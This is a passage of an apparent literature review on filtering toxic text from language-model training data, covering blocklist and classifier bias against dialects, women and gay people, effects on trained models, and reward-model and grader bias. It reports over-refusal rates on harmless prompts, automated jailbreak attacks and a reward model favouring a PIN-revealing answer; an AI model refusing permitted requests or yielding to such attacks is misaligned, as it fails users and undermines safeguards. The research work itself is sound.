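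In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version built without the list of banned words. The list removed 30 million of the 395 million pages (7.6%), but those pages held 21% of the text. They were on average more than three times as long as the pages that stayed, and a longer page has more chances to include a banned word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 31% of the pages were in largely sexual clusters. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The other 69% of pages weren't necessarily harmless, since a page about politics can still be full of slurs.

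The list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned any other identity the researchers searched for. They read a sample of 50 such pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or not sexual. If the aim was to remove sexual material, most of these pages were correctly removed, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

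C4's word blocklist removed 42% of pages in African-American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. Some of this gap probably comes from words that are insults in one dialect and friendly in another. The dialect labels are uncertain because they come from a model trained on tweets. That model labeled 97.8% of C4 as white-aligned English, so the two higher figures describe a small and perhaps unusual set of pages.

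C4's cleaning seems to have worked much better on pornography than on hate and violence. According to labels Mendu and colleagues obtained from GPT-4 Omni, toxic sexual pages make up 2.2% of Common Crawl and 0.5% of C4, while toxic pages about hate and violence make up 0.2% of Common Crawl and 0.3% of C4. C4 also went through other cleaning steps, so the word list doesn't account for the whole difference.

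Dodge and colleagues advised developers not to use blocklists on web data. Five years later, *From Data to Device* (2026), which presents a small German language model, describes a filter based on the German and English versions of the same list. The C4 rule deletes a page for a single listed word, but this gentler filter deletes a page only if the share of listed words exceeds a limit. A 1,000-word article on sexual health that uses "sex" five times would score 0.5% and might well stay.

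The German model's developers also block web addresses, using a list called UT1 that schools normally use to control internet access. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) reports that Fabrice Prigent, who maintains the list, updates it two or three times a week, and that its adult section has about 3.7 million entries. Because the software doesn't have to read the page, blocking addresses takes little computation and can't remove a medical article as pornography because of a single word. But it can remove a lot of ordinary text, since the adult section includes some social networks where users can post pornography. Arnett and colleagues point out that it also doesn't directly address other kinds of abuse, such as a racist comment on a site that isn't on the list.

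### Seven filters on the same pages

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and then tested seven filters based on the methods they found. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. Software picked out people's names and matched them to Wikipedia articles and to a database of 10.8 million people that records gender and origin. "Post-colonial" in their study includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

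Two of the filters are word lists: the C4 list and a list of slurs derived from the Hatebase database. Three are classifiers: Perspective, profanity-check and a fastText model (a small, fast classifier) that other developers had used to clean the Dolma collection. The researchers set the threshold at 0.8 for Perspective and profanity-check.

The other two are quality filters, which aren't designed to detect harm. Each was trained to distinguish good writing from random web pages, and deletes text that too closely resembles the random pages. One used Wikipedia for its examples of good writing, and the other used OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

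The table shows the average number of mentions in a sample and the share that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions before filtering | 22,185 | 85,276 | 5,292 | 15,272 |
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
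| fastText | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality, Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality, OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The fastText filter removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men. For profanity-check, the rate for Western women was about four times as high. Perspective's differences were tiny, since a rate of 0.13% instead of 0.11% means removing about four more mentions of Western women per sample.

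Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harm systematically make women more underrepresented. The effect is consistent in direction but small across the whole collection. Women account for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the C4 word list, which removed more than any of the other four harm filters. The OpenWebText quality filter, by contrast, raises women's share to 24.7%.

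The filters also change which women remain in the data, and this may matter more. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but it isn't among the five most common occupations of Western women in the samples. "Model" was similarly over-represented among post-colonial women whose mentions were removed. For men, the occupations in the removed mentions were much the same as in the samples. Part of the gender gap may therefore come from filters removing sexual text, as their developers intended, though a sentence isn't harmful just because it names a pornographic actor.

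Other deletions look like mistakes. One of the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list was "married to", so that filter would delete "She was married to a diplomat." The five most frequent matches for the C4 list included "dick". Because the study used sentences that name people, some of those matches are probably men called Dick, which would inflate the removal rate for men.

### Disagreement between filters

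The fastText classifier flagged 2,649 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Perspective 459. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText flagged. If the two had ranked the sentences in the same order, the overlap would have been 81%, so a difference in strictness explains little of the disagreement. A developer who switched from one to the other would delete a similar amount of text, but mostly different sentences. Of the sentences that Perspective flagged, profanity-check also flagged 90% and fastText 77%.

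Quality filters are a poor substitute for word lists and classifiers. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of those that a word list or classifier had flagged. (The paper gives 90.5% in a table and 93.5% in the text.) The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones, which raised the flagged share by about a quarter. One possible reason is that news reports and novels discuss crime and sex in well-formed prose, while many of the pages that quality filters delete are advertisements.

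The study covers only named people who could be matched to Wikipedia, so it doesn't count phrases such as "a Muslim woman" or "the pensioners next door". Its sources contain more men than women and more Westerners than post-colonial people. Nobody checked whether each flagged sentence was harmful, so the filters may have removed more mentions of women partly because more of the sentences about women were abusive or pornographic. The researchers didn't train a model on the filtered text.

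*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a follow-up by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), addresses some of these gaps. It counts words for groups as well as names, and two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences. The C4 word list flagged 61% of sentences that mention women and 47% of those that mention men. For transgender and cisgender people, the figures were 77% and 49%.

These rates are so high because they cover only sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged, so they can't be compared with the 4.2% in the table above. They also don't show what share of all text about transgender people a filter would delete.

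The two students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by filters. One of these, flagged by the fastText classifier, explains how to examine a wart. The researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed, so the 88.5% figure doesn't estimate how often filters are wrong on ordinary pages. They also asked the students whether to remove each sentence, given the harm of keeping it and the harm of losing it, not whether it was toxic. The students agreed with each other 85% of the time.

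### Warnings and rewriting

Arnett and colleagues use Llama 3.1 to write warnings for mildly toxic passages in their collection of old books and newspapers and to rewrite the worst ones, rather than deleting them. For a warning, the model receives the passage and the definitions of the five kinds of bias, but not the classifier's grades, so that the grades don't influence the warning. The warning has to explain why the passage may be harmful, using cultural, ethical, legal or moral arguments, or state that it isn't. It stays in the training data either way. The team translated the instructions into each language so that a French passage would get a French warning.

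The model has to rewrite the passage to remove the prejudice, keep the style and tone, and list its changes. If it finds nothing toxic, it returns the passage unchanged. If the passage contains only prejudice, it rewrites the whole text to oppose that prejudice.

This has advantages over deletion. If the classifier wrongly flags a newspaper report about a hospital for disabled children, a filter would delete the report, but the second model can correct the mistake and leave the text in the collection. A warning could also teach a model why a passage is prejudiced, which it can't learn if the passage is deleted. And the collection keeps almost all of its text.

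Rewriting is a serious problem for historical text because it falsifies the record. If an 1880 editorial says that Catholics can't think for themselves and the rewritten version praises their independence, a model trained on it learns a false account of what newspapers printed at the time. A developer could reduce this problem by marking the passage as rewritten or keeping the original with a warning.

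Warnings leave the prejudiced passage in the data, where a model can still learn from it. If the classifier mistakenly flags a harmless passage about disability, the warning would add a discussion of whether the passage is offensive, and thousands of these might teach a model to treat disability as a sensitive subject. The second check isn't independent, because Llama 3.1 performs it and also produced the labels used to train the classifier. If Llama 3.1 misclassifies news about violence as violent, it may make the same mistake in both steps.

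Arnett and colleagues didn't compare models trained on deleted, labelled and rewritten versions of the same collection, so the case for their method rests on argument. A warning seems the better choice for text that is scarce and historically valuable. On the open web, developers can replace a deleted page with another, so they have less reason to pay for a language model to write a warning for each page.

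### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Stranisci and Hardmeier found that newer technical reports generally contain less detail about filtering. They list ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports don't mention a filter for harm, though the developers may still have used one. Two recent projects with open training data give much more detail.

*Apertus* (2025) describes a family of Swiss language models trained on text in 1,811 languages. The developers trained and published toxicity classifiers for nine of these languages, mostly using ToxicCommons. They labelled a passage toxic if any of its five grades was above 0, so a hint of violence got the same label as a call for murder. In Arnett and colleagues' training set, roughly 70% of the passages with any grade above 0 had one for violence, so the Apertus classifiers may have learned to recognise violence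 better than prejudice. ToxicCommons also has no Chinese text, and the Chinese examples the developers added cover only toxicity related to sexuality.

The Apertus developers then deleted the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language. This makes the amount of deleted text predictable, but the percentage is the same however much toxic text a language contains. If 1% of Polish documents are toxic, at least four-fifths of the deleted ones are harmless. If 10% of Portuguese documents are toxic, at least half of the toxic ones stay in the training data.

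Much of the English text didn't go through this filter. The developers exempted code, mathematics and two collections of educational web pages, which they considered filtered already. One of these, FineWeb-Edu, supplied all the general English web text in the first stage of training. Selecting educational pages is probably stricter than the quality filters that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested, but their results are a good reason to check how much toxic text is left.

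*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pipeline that started with 252.6 billion web documents. The developers blocked the addresses of spam and adult sites, then removed pages that were too short, too long, repetitive or not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced the total to 9.7 billion. The main description of this process doesn't mention a toxicity classifier. For Dolma, the dataset used to train the first OLMo model, the developers used one classifier for hate and another for sexual content.

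They do describe a quality classifier, trained on chatbot conversations and answers to questions as examples of good text. They sorted the pages by topic and quality, left out the lowest-scoring ones and repeated the best up to seven times. The final mix contains about a third of the 9.7 billion documents. If this classifier treats groups as differently as the OpenWebText filter did, it could change who appears in the training data far more than a toxicity filter that deletes 1% of sentences.

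## How filtering changes the model trained on what is left

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, so it learns most about what appears most often in its training data. When a filter wrongly deletes harmless text about a group, or in the group's dialect, the model has fewer examples and may predict such text less well. The model can also learn prejudice from text the filter misses.

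The two errors can also combine. Suppose a collection has 1,000 texts about gay people, 100 of them prejudiced. A filter catches only 30 of the prejudiced texts, because most are politely worded, and wrongly deletes 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Of the 880 texts left, 70 (8%) are prejudiced, compared with 10% before. If the filter had wrongly deleted 360 harmless texts, 610 would be left and 11.5% would be prejudiced. For a group with base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f, the prejudiced share after filtering is:

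b · (1 − r) / (b · (1 − r) + (1 − b) · (1 − f))

If a filter removes a larger share of the harmless texts about a group than of the prejudiced ones, prejudiced texts make up a larger share of what remains than they did before filtering.

### Training on filtered text

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4. They then trained the same kind of model on three versions of C4 that excluded every document scoring above a Perspective threshold.

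The table's third column gives the share of harmless prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective. The last two columns give the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the loss rises by 0.1, the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability on average.

| Training data | Documents kept | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Loss on documents scoring below 0.1 | Loss on documents scoring 0.5 or more |
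|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

These thresholds are very low. Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more, so even at a threshold of 0.2, at least 96% of the deleted documents scored below 0.5. Deleting the first 15% of documents brought most of the benefit. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 removed another 35% of the documents and reduced toxic continuations by only three percentage points. The model trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted text about as well as a model less than a third of its size trained on unfiltered data.

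Filtering raised the model's loss more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than those about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68). In these cases, filtering created a disadvantage that the original model didn't have. The unfiltered model's loss was already higher on tweets in African-American English (5.53) than on tweets in white-aligned English (4.77), and filtering widened that gap.

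The experiment by Welbl and colleagues is good evidence that this kind of filtering widens gaps between groups, but it doesn't show how much of the widening is due to Perspective's false positives. They didn't train a model on C4 with the same number of documents deleted at random, so some of the extra loss may come from having less text, which might hurt rarely mentioned groups most.

Although a large gap in loss is evidence of bias, a small gap doesn't rule bias out, as Welbl and colleagues prove for filters that screen a model's output. If the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a text of n tokens can rise by at most −ln(ε) / n per token. Suppose a filter accepts only one in a hundred texts about actresses but nearly all other texts. For texts of 100 tokens, the loss per token rises by at most 4.6 / 100, or about 0.05, even though the system has almost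 stopped writing about actresses.

Since Perspective both filtered the training data and scored the models' outputs, the researchers also had people rate 300 continuations for each model or method. The human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the reduction in toxicity was real. But people disagreed more with the high scores that remained. After the strongest measures, most continuations that scored above 0.75 were false positives, as one would expect when the base rate of toxicity falls. Of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay".

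Perspective scored at least one of the unfiltered model's continuations as toxic for 72% of prompts in African-American English and 59% of those in white-aligned English. After the strictest filter, the figures were 22% and 14%. Human raters found no clear difference between the dialects with either model, but they rated only 100 continuations per model and dialect, too few to detect a modest gap.

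### Detoxifying a finished model

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar gaps, but none of their methods filters the original training data. They started with a finished model, GPT-2 medium, and tried four ways of making its output less toxic:

- training it further on comments that people had labelled harmless;
- using a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes (a method called PPLM);
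- combining its predictions with those of a smaller model trained to avoid toxicity (GeDi);
- generating ten continuations and keeping the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

All four methods relied on labels from Civil Comments. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

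To compare dialects, the researchers used pairs of tweets with the same meaning in both kinds of English, so a difference in topic can't explain the results. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English. This ratio rose to nearly 400 as the researchers made GeDi stronger. That setting was extreme, so the figure is little guide to a typical chatbot, but the gap grew with strength for every method whose perplexity they measured.

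Human ratings showed the difference too. The researchers gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked crowd workers to compare the detoxified continuations with GPT-2's own. The workers preferred GeDi's continuation for staying on topic half as often when the prompt was in African-American English as when it was in the other dialect.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labels, which too often mark harmless comments as toxic when they mention minorities or use the dialect. They didn't repeat the experiment with corrected labels, so this cause is inferred. Part of the general loss of quality comes from training on news comments and testing on tweets. Still, developers who detoxify a model later instead of filtering its training data may not avoid the harm caused by a filter's false positives, because a biased classifier can do similar damage at that stage.

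### Unlearning how to recognise toxicity

A model trained on little abusive text may also be worse at identifying abuse. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, several of them on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective. They started from a version of C4 that hadn't been filtered with the list of banned words. Before each test, they trained the model further on examples of the task.

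| Documents deleted | Documents kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

The models trained on heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity. The filter in the last row deletes the least toxic documents instead of the most toxic, and the model trained on the remaining documents was the best at recognising toxicity on every dataset in the study. Further training on labelled examples didn't make up for what the filters had removed.

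Welbl and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. A toxicity classifier that used their 1.4-billion-parameter model's internal representations had an F1 of 0.78 when the model was trained on all of C4, and 0.73 when it was trained on the most strictly filtered version. If the pattern holds for larger models, a guard model built on a language model trained on heavily filtered data may miss more toxic text.

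Longpre and colleagues note that question answering may have suffered simply because the models had less text. But a quality filter that deleted 27% of C4 improved question answering by 1.2%. Quality filters also made the models better at recognising toxicity and more likely to produce it. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that one quality filter raised the share of sentences flagged as harmful, which could explain the more toxic output. That can't be the full explanation, because deleting the highest-quality documents also made the output more toxic.

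The researchers trained one model for each setting, so differences of less than a percentage point may be due to chance. They also tested for toxic output with prompts about gender, race and religion, but combined the results, so it is unclear whether filtering helped one group more than another.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

If models need some abuse in their training data to recognise it, adding more might make it easier to stop them from producing it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist and sexist abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The largest mixture had 25.7 billion tokens. They trained the model twice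 on each mixture, with different random starting points.

As expected, the models wrote more toxic text as the 4chan share rose to 20%. The researchers then tried to correct the models. The simplest method was a prompt that asked for respectful output. They also tried steering, which changes the model's internal activity as it writes; supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on good answers; and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers.

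The table compares the model trained with no 4chan data and the one trained with 10%. Toxicity is Perspective's score, from 0 to 100, for continuations of 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). Loss is measured on ordinary web text, so a higher loss means the correction did more damage to the model's general ability.

| Correction | No 4chan: ToxiGen | No 4chan: RTP | No 4chan: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
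|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

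With every correction method, the model trained on data that included 4chan was less toxic than the one trained without it. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, but they were still less toxic than the model trained without 4chan.

Strong steering gave the 4chan model the lowest scores, 2.6 and 7.1, but it also raised the model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which nearly doubles its perplexity. A fairer comparison uses corrections that result in similar losses. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the other model both give a loss of just under 2.9. At that level, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). DPO provides better evidence, since the two models' losses are almost equal and the 4chan model is clearly less toxic on both collections.

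### Why toxic text might help

Li, Chen and colleagues explain the result with the idea that a model represents each feature of a text, such as toxicity, as a direction in its internal activity. A model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so some of the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

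Here vᵢ is the unit vector in the direction of feature i. An entanglement of 0 means this direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another feature's. Steering pushes the model's activations away from the toxicity direction. If that direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the one for medical vocabulary, a push of 5 units also shifts the medical feature by 4 units, compared with 1 unit at an overlap of 0.2.

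In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve features, the features that were rare in training had the highest entanglement, which fell as the researchers added more examples of them. They suggest that a model trained on clean text has too few examples of toxicity to give the concept its own direction.

They then looked for signs of this in Olmo-1B by training simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxicity from the activity of each attention head (a component that combines information from different tokens). The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model whose training data was 25% 4chan, and more heads had very accurate probes. Steering uses the best 30 heads, so the accuracy of the top probes may matter more than the average across all heads.

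The losses in the table fit this explanation less well. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the model without 4chan. If toxicity were less entangled in the 4chan model, steering should do less damage to its other abilities. The comparison may be unfair, though, because the same steering setting may change activity more in a model whose activity varies more with toxicity. The probes show that the 4chan model represents toxicity more clearly, but not that this is why the corrections worked better.

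There is also no comparison with a model trained on an equal amount of harmless forum posts. 4chan contains slang, arguments and replies as well as abuse, and adding any of these to a training set of clean web pages might make the model easier to correct.

### Larger models and bias against groups

Applying the 10% figure to a large model would be risky. A billion parameters is small by current standards, and a bigger model has more dimensions, so it may be able to represent toxicity separately after seeing far fewer examples. The researchers say that developers should find the right share of toxic data by experiment. C4 is also unusually clean, while ordinary web pages still contain some toxic text after light filtering, so the result is a better argument against strict filtering than for adding 4chan data.

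The researchers also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. With strong steering, 46% of 200 attacks succeeded against the model trained without 4chan data, and 38.5% succeeded against the model trained with 10% 4chan data. This difference of 15 attacks could easily be due to chance.

The study shows even less about bias against groups. The toxic ToxiGen prompts target 13 groups, including ethnic minorities and disabled people, but the results combine all 13. Perspective scored the outputs, and it misses much implicit hatred, so a steered model could have replaced slurs with polite stereotypes and still received a very low toxicity score.

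### Does removing toxic text reduce stereotypes?

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) directly tested how toxic text affects stereotypes. They trained small models from scratch on about 100 million words, few enough that a training run takes about 30 hours on one processor. They measured bias with pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference.

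Classifiers had flagged 3.4% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. Deleting these lowered the bias score considerably and language ability slightly. Deleting an equal number of harmless sentences reduced ability by a similar amount but bias much less. This control, which the older studies lacked, shows that the drop in bias didn't come just from having less text.

The experiment leaves one other explanation open. Greco and colleagues found that many identity words raise the scores given by Detoxify, one of the classifiers used. If Detoxify deleted many harmless sentences about minorities, the model may have learned less about those groups altogether, which could make it less likely to prefer stereotypes about them. The control deleted harmless sentences at random, so it doesn't rule this out. A better control would delete harmless sentences that mention the same groups.

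Trhlik and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 rewrite the toxic sentences instead of deleting them. This slightly improved the trained model's language ability but barely reduced its bias, possibly because the rewritten text carried over some of Llama's biases. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) applies the same approach to 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages, to remove the abuse while keeping any useful facts. A low toxicity score for the rewritten text wouldn't show that a model trained on it is less prejudiced, since Trhlik and colleagues removed the rude wording from their sentences with little effect on stereotypes.

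In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked stereotypes across more than 780 checkpoints saved during the training of language models with up to 13 billion parameters. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has a billion parameters, the bias score rose fastest during the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards.

They then checked whether the stereotypes came from word patterns in the training text, using pointwise mutual information:

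PMI(x, y) = log( p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) )

If "nurse" appears in 1% of passages, "she" in 20% and both together in 0.6%, they occur together three times as often as chance would predict, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the natural log of 3, or about 1.1. The models tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when its words were more strongly associated in the training text. This is a correlation, but it suggests that models learn many stereotypes from ordinary sentences that no toxicity filter would flag.

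Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models trained on different data. None of these comparisons isolates a toxicity filter, but they show that the effect of filtering on bias can be unpredictable. Removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50 on both of their tests but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two. Keeping only the top 10% of documents by quality raised the bias score on one test by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

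Chance could explain some of this. When the researchers compared ten models that differed only in their random starting point, the overall score on the same test varied by 3.9 points, and the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. Those models were smaller, with 410 million parameters, so larger models may vary by different amounts. Even so, comparing one model trained with a filter to one trained without gives little evidence about any single kind of prejudice.

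### Dialect and reward models

After pretraining, many developers train a chatbot with a reward model, which scores possible answers so that the chatbot learns to give higher-scoring ones. Reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, not from toxicity labels, but they can also be biased against a dialect.

In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software to convert the texts from mainstream English into African-American English. On the converted texts, the models picked the better answer four percentage points less often on average, and seven points less often at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, one model rated the refusal higher, but when the same prompt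 was in African-American English, it rated the answer that gave a PIN higher.

All 17 models also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African-American English. A chatbot trained with them would learn to answer in mainstream English whichever dialect the user wrote in. Not everyone would object to this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African-American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that didn't.

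The converted texts may exaggerate the bias. In earlier work, speakers of African-American English rated sentences from part of the conversion software only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have been penalising awkward writing. On 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African-American English higher and two showed no significant difference. These texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that the models are less accurate on converted texts, but it doesn't establish a general bias against the dialect.

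Researchers have found that pretraining filters delete more of the African-American English in their data than of other text, and that some finished models handle the dialect worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) explicitly connects the two. It cites *Data Caricatures* (2025), which found that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training collections, and presents the dialect's poor treatment in finished models as a direct result. But the reward models in Mire and colleagues' study had also seen very little of the dialect in their preference data, which could cause the same problem without any filter. Welbl and colleagues come closest to measuring whether filtering causes the problem, but they used a model from 2021 and tested prediction, not how well a chatbot serves its users.

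Safety training doesn't always make a model's treatment of dialect worse. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B with one that had its safety measures removed. On questions in African-American English, the version without safety measures was about as accurate but explained its answers in simpler language. The paper's interpretation is that safety measures limit how much the model adjusts its style to the dialect. However, the comparison covers only answers to African-American English, so the altered model may write more simply for everyone.

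### Filter, label or correct

The argument for filtering early is that a model can't easily reproduce text it wasn't trained on. Li, Chen and colleagues cite research which found that later training suppresses toxic behaviour without erasing it, and that further fine-tuning can bring it back, even by accident. This matters most for developers who publish a model's weights, since anyone can then fine-tune it. But models trained on strictly filtered data made worse predictions for some groups and were worse at recognising abuse. A very lenient filter seems to do little harm. In Longpre and colleagues' study, deleting only documents with scores above 0.95 removed 2% of the text and didn't reduce average performance in question answering.

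Labelling keeps toxic text in the training data but marks it as toxic. Li, Chen and colleagues tested two versions, one that adds a numerical toxicity score to the training text and one that adds a sentence saying whether the text is toxic. Developers then prompt the trained model for text with a low score or a harmless label. On ToxiGen, toxicity fell from 41 to 22 with scores and to 19 with sentences. On RTP, it fell only from 31 to 28 with scores and to 30 with sentences. Labelling should preserve a model's knowledge of a dialect better than deletion does. However, if the classifier labels too much African-American English as toxic, a model prompted for harmless text may avoid the dialect.

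Correction after pretraining has the best results for openly toxic language. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) presents a method that made models with 7 and 8 billion parameters less toxic and changed their scores on a mathematics test by only one percentage point. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) filtered text about AI rather than toxic text, and found that the differences between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared after post-training. All the models in that comparison were also trained on extra examples of AI behaving well, so it isn't a test of correction alone.

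Stereotypes are harder to correct. Yahia and colleagues compared three models before and after post-training and found only modest changes. The preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 but fell by 9% in Llama 3.2. These figures measure which sentences a model assigns a higher probability, and a chatbot may not express a stereotype in its answers even if it still assigns it a high probability. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes research by Hofmann and colleagues that found such a difference in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models described African Americans positively when the text named their race, but produced negative judgments about people who wrote in African-American English.

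For rude and abusive language, the evidence favours deleting only the highest-scoring text and correcting the model afterwards. This evidence comes mostly from models with fewer than two billion parameters, so a developer of a large model should test the approach before relying on it. For stereotypes, the only direct evidence that removing toxic text helps comes from Trhlik and colleagues' very small models, and Yahia and colleagues' results suggest that waiting until post-training is often too late. Reducing stereotypes will probably require changing how the training data describes each group, for example by adding text. In another experiment, Trhlik and colleagues added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word. This clearly reduced bias, while duplicating an equal number of random sentences had only a small effect.

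## Screening and grading model outputs

Developers can use the same classifier to screen a finished model's answers and to grade the model. Screening blocks or replaces individual answers. Grading averages the scores of thousands of answers into one figure, which researchers use to compare models.

In screening, each error affects one user. If a teenager asks a chatbot how to tell his parents he is gay, a false positive blocks a helpful answer, and a false negative could let through an answer that calls homosexuality a disease. In grading, nobody may notice the individual mistakes, but they change the total. If a share b of a model's answers is harmful, a grader with recall r and false positive rate f will report a harmful share of:

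r · b + f · (1 − b)

Suppose 2% of a general chatbot's answers are harmful, and the grader has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The grader flags 2.6% of the answers. A chatbot for gay teenagers gives harmful answers 1% of the time, but identity words in its answers raise the false positive rate to 3%. The grader flags 3.8% of its answers, so the safer chatbot ranks lower. A third chatbot gives harmful answers 2% of the time but words its prejudice politely, which lowers recall to 30%. The grader flags 1.6% of its answers, so it ranks first. Testing more answers wouldn't correct this ranking, because the grader would keep making the same kinds of errors at the same rates.

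### Refusals and harmful answers by group

A chatbot also does some screening when it refuses a request. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 downloadable models on harmless and harmful prompts and had two other language models judge the answers. The table shows results for four of the models on OR-Bench, which includes many harmless prompts that sound risky.

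| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

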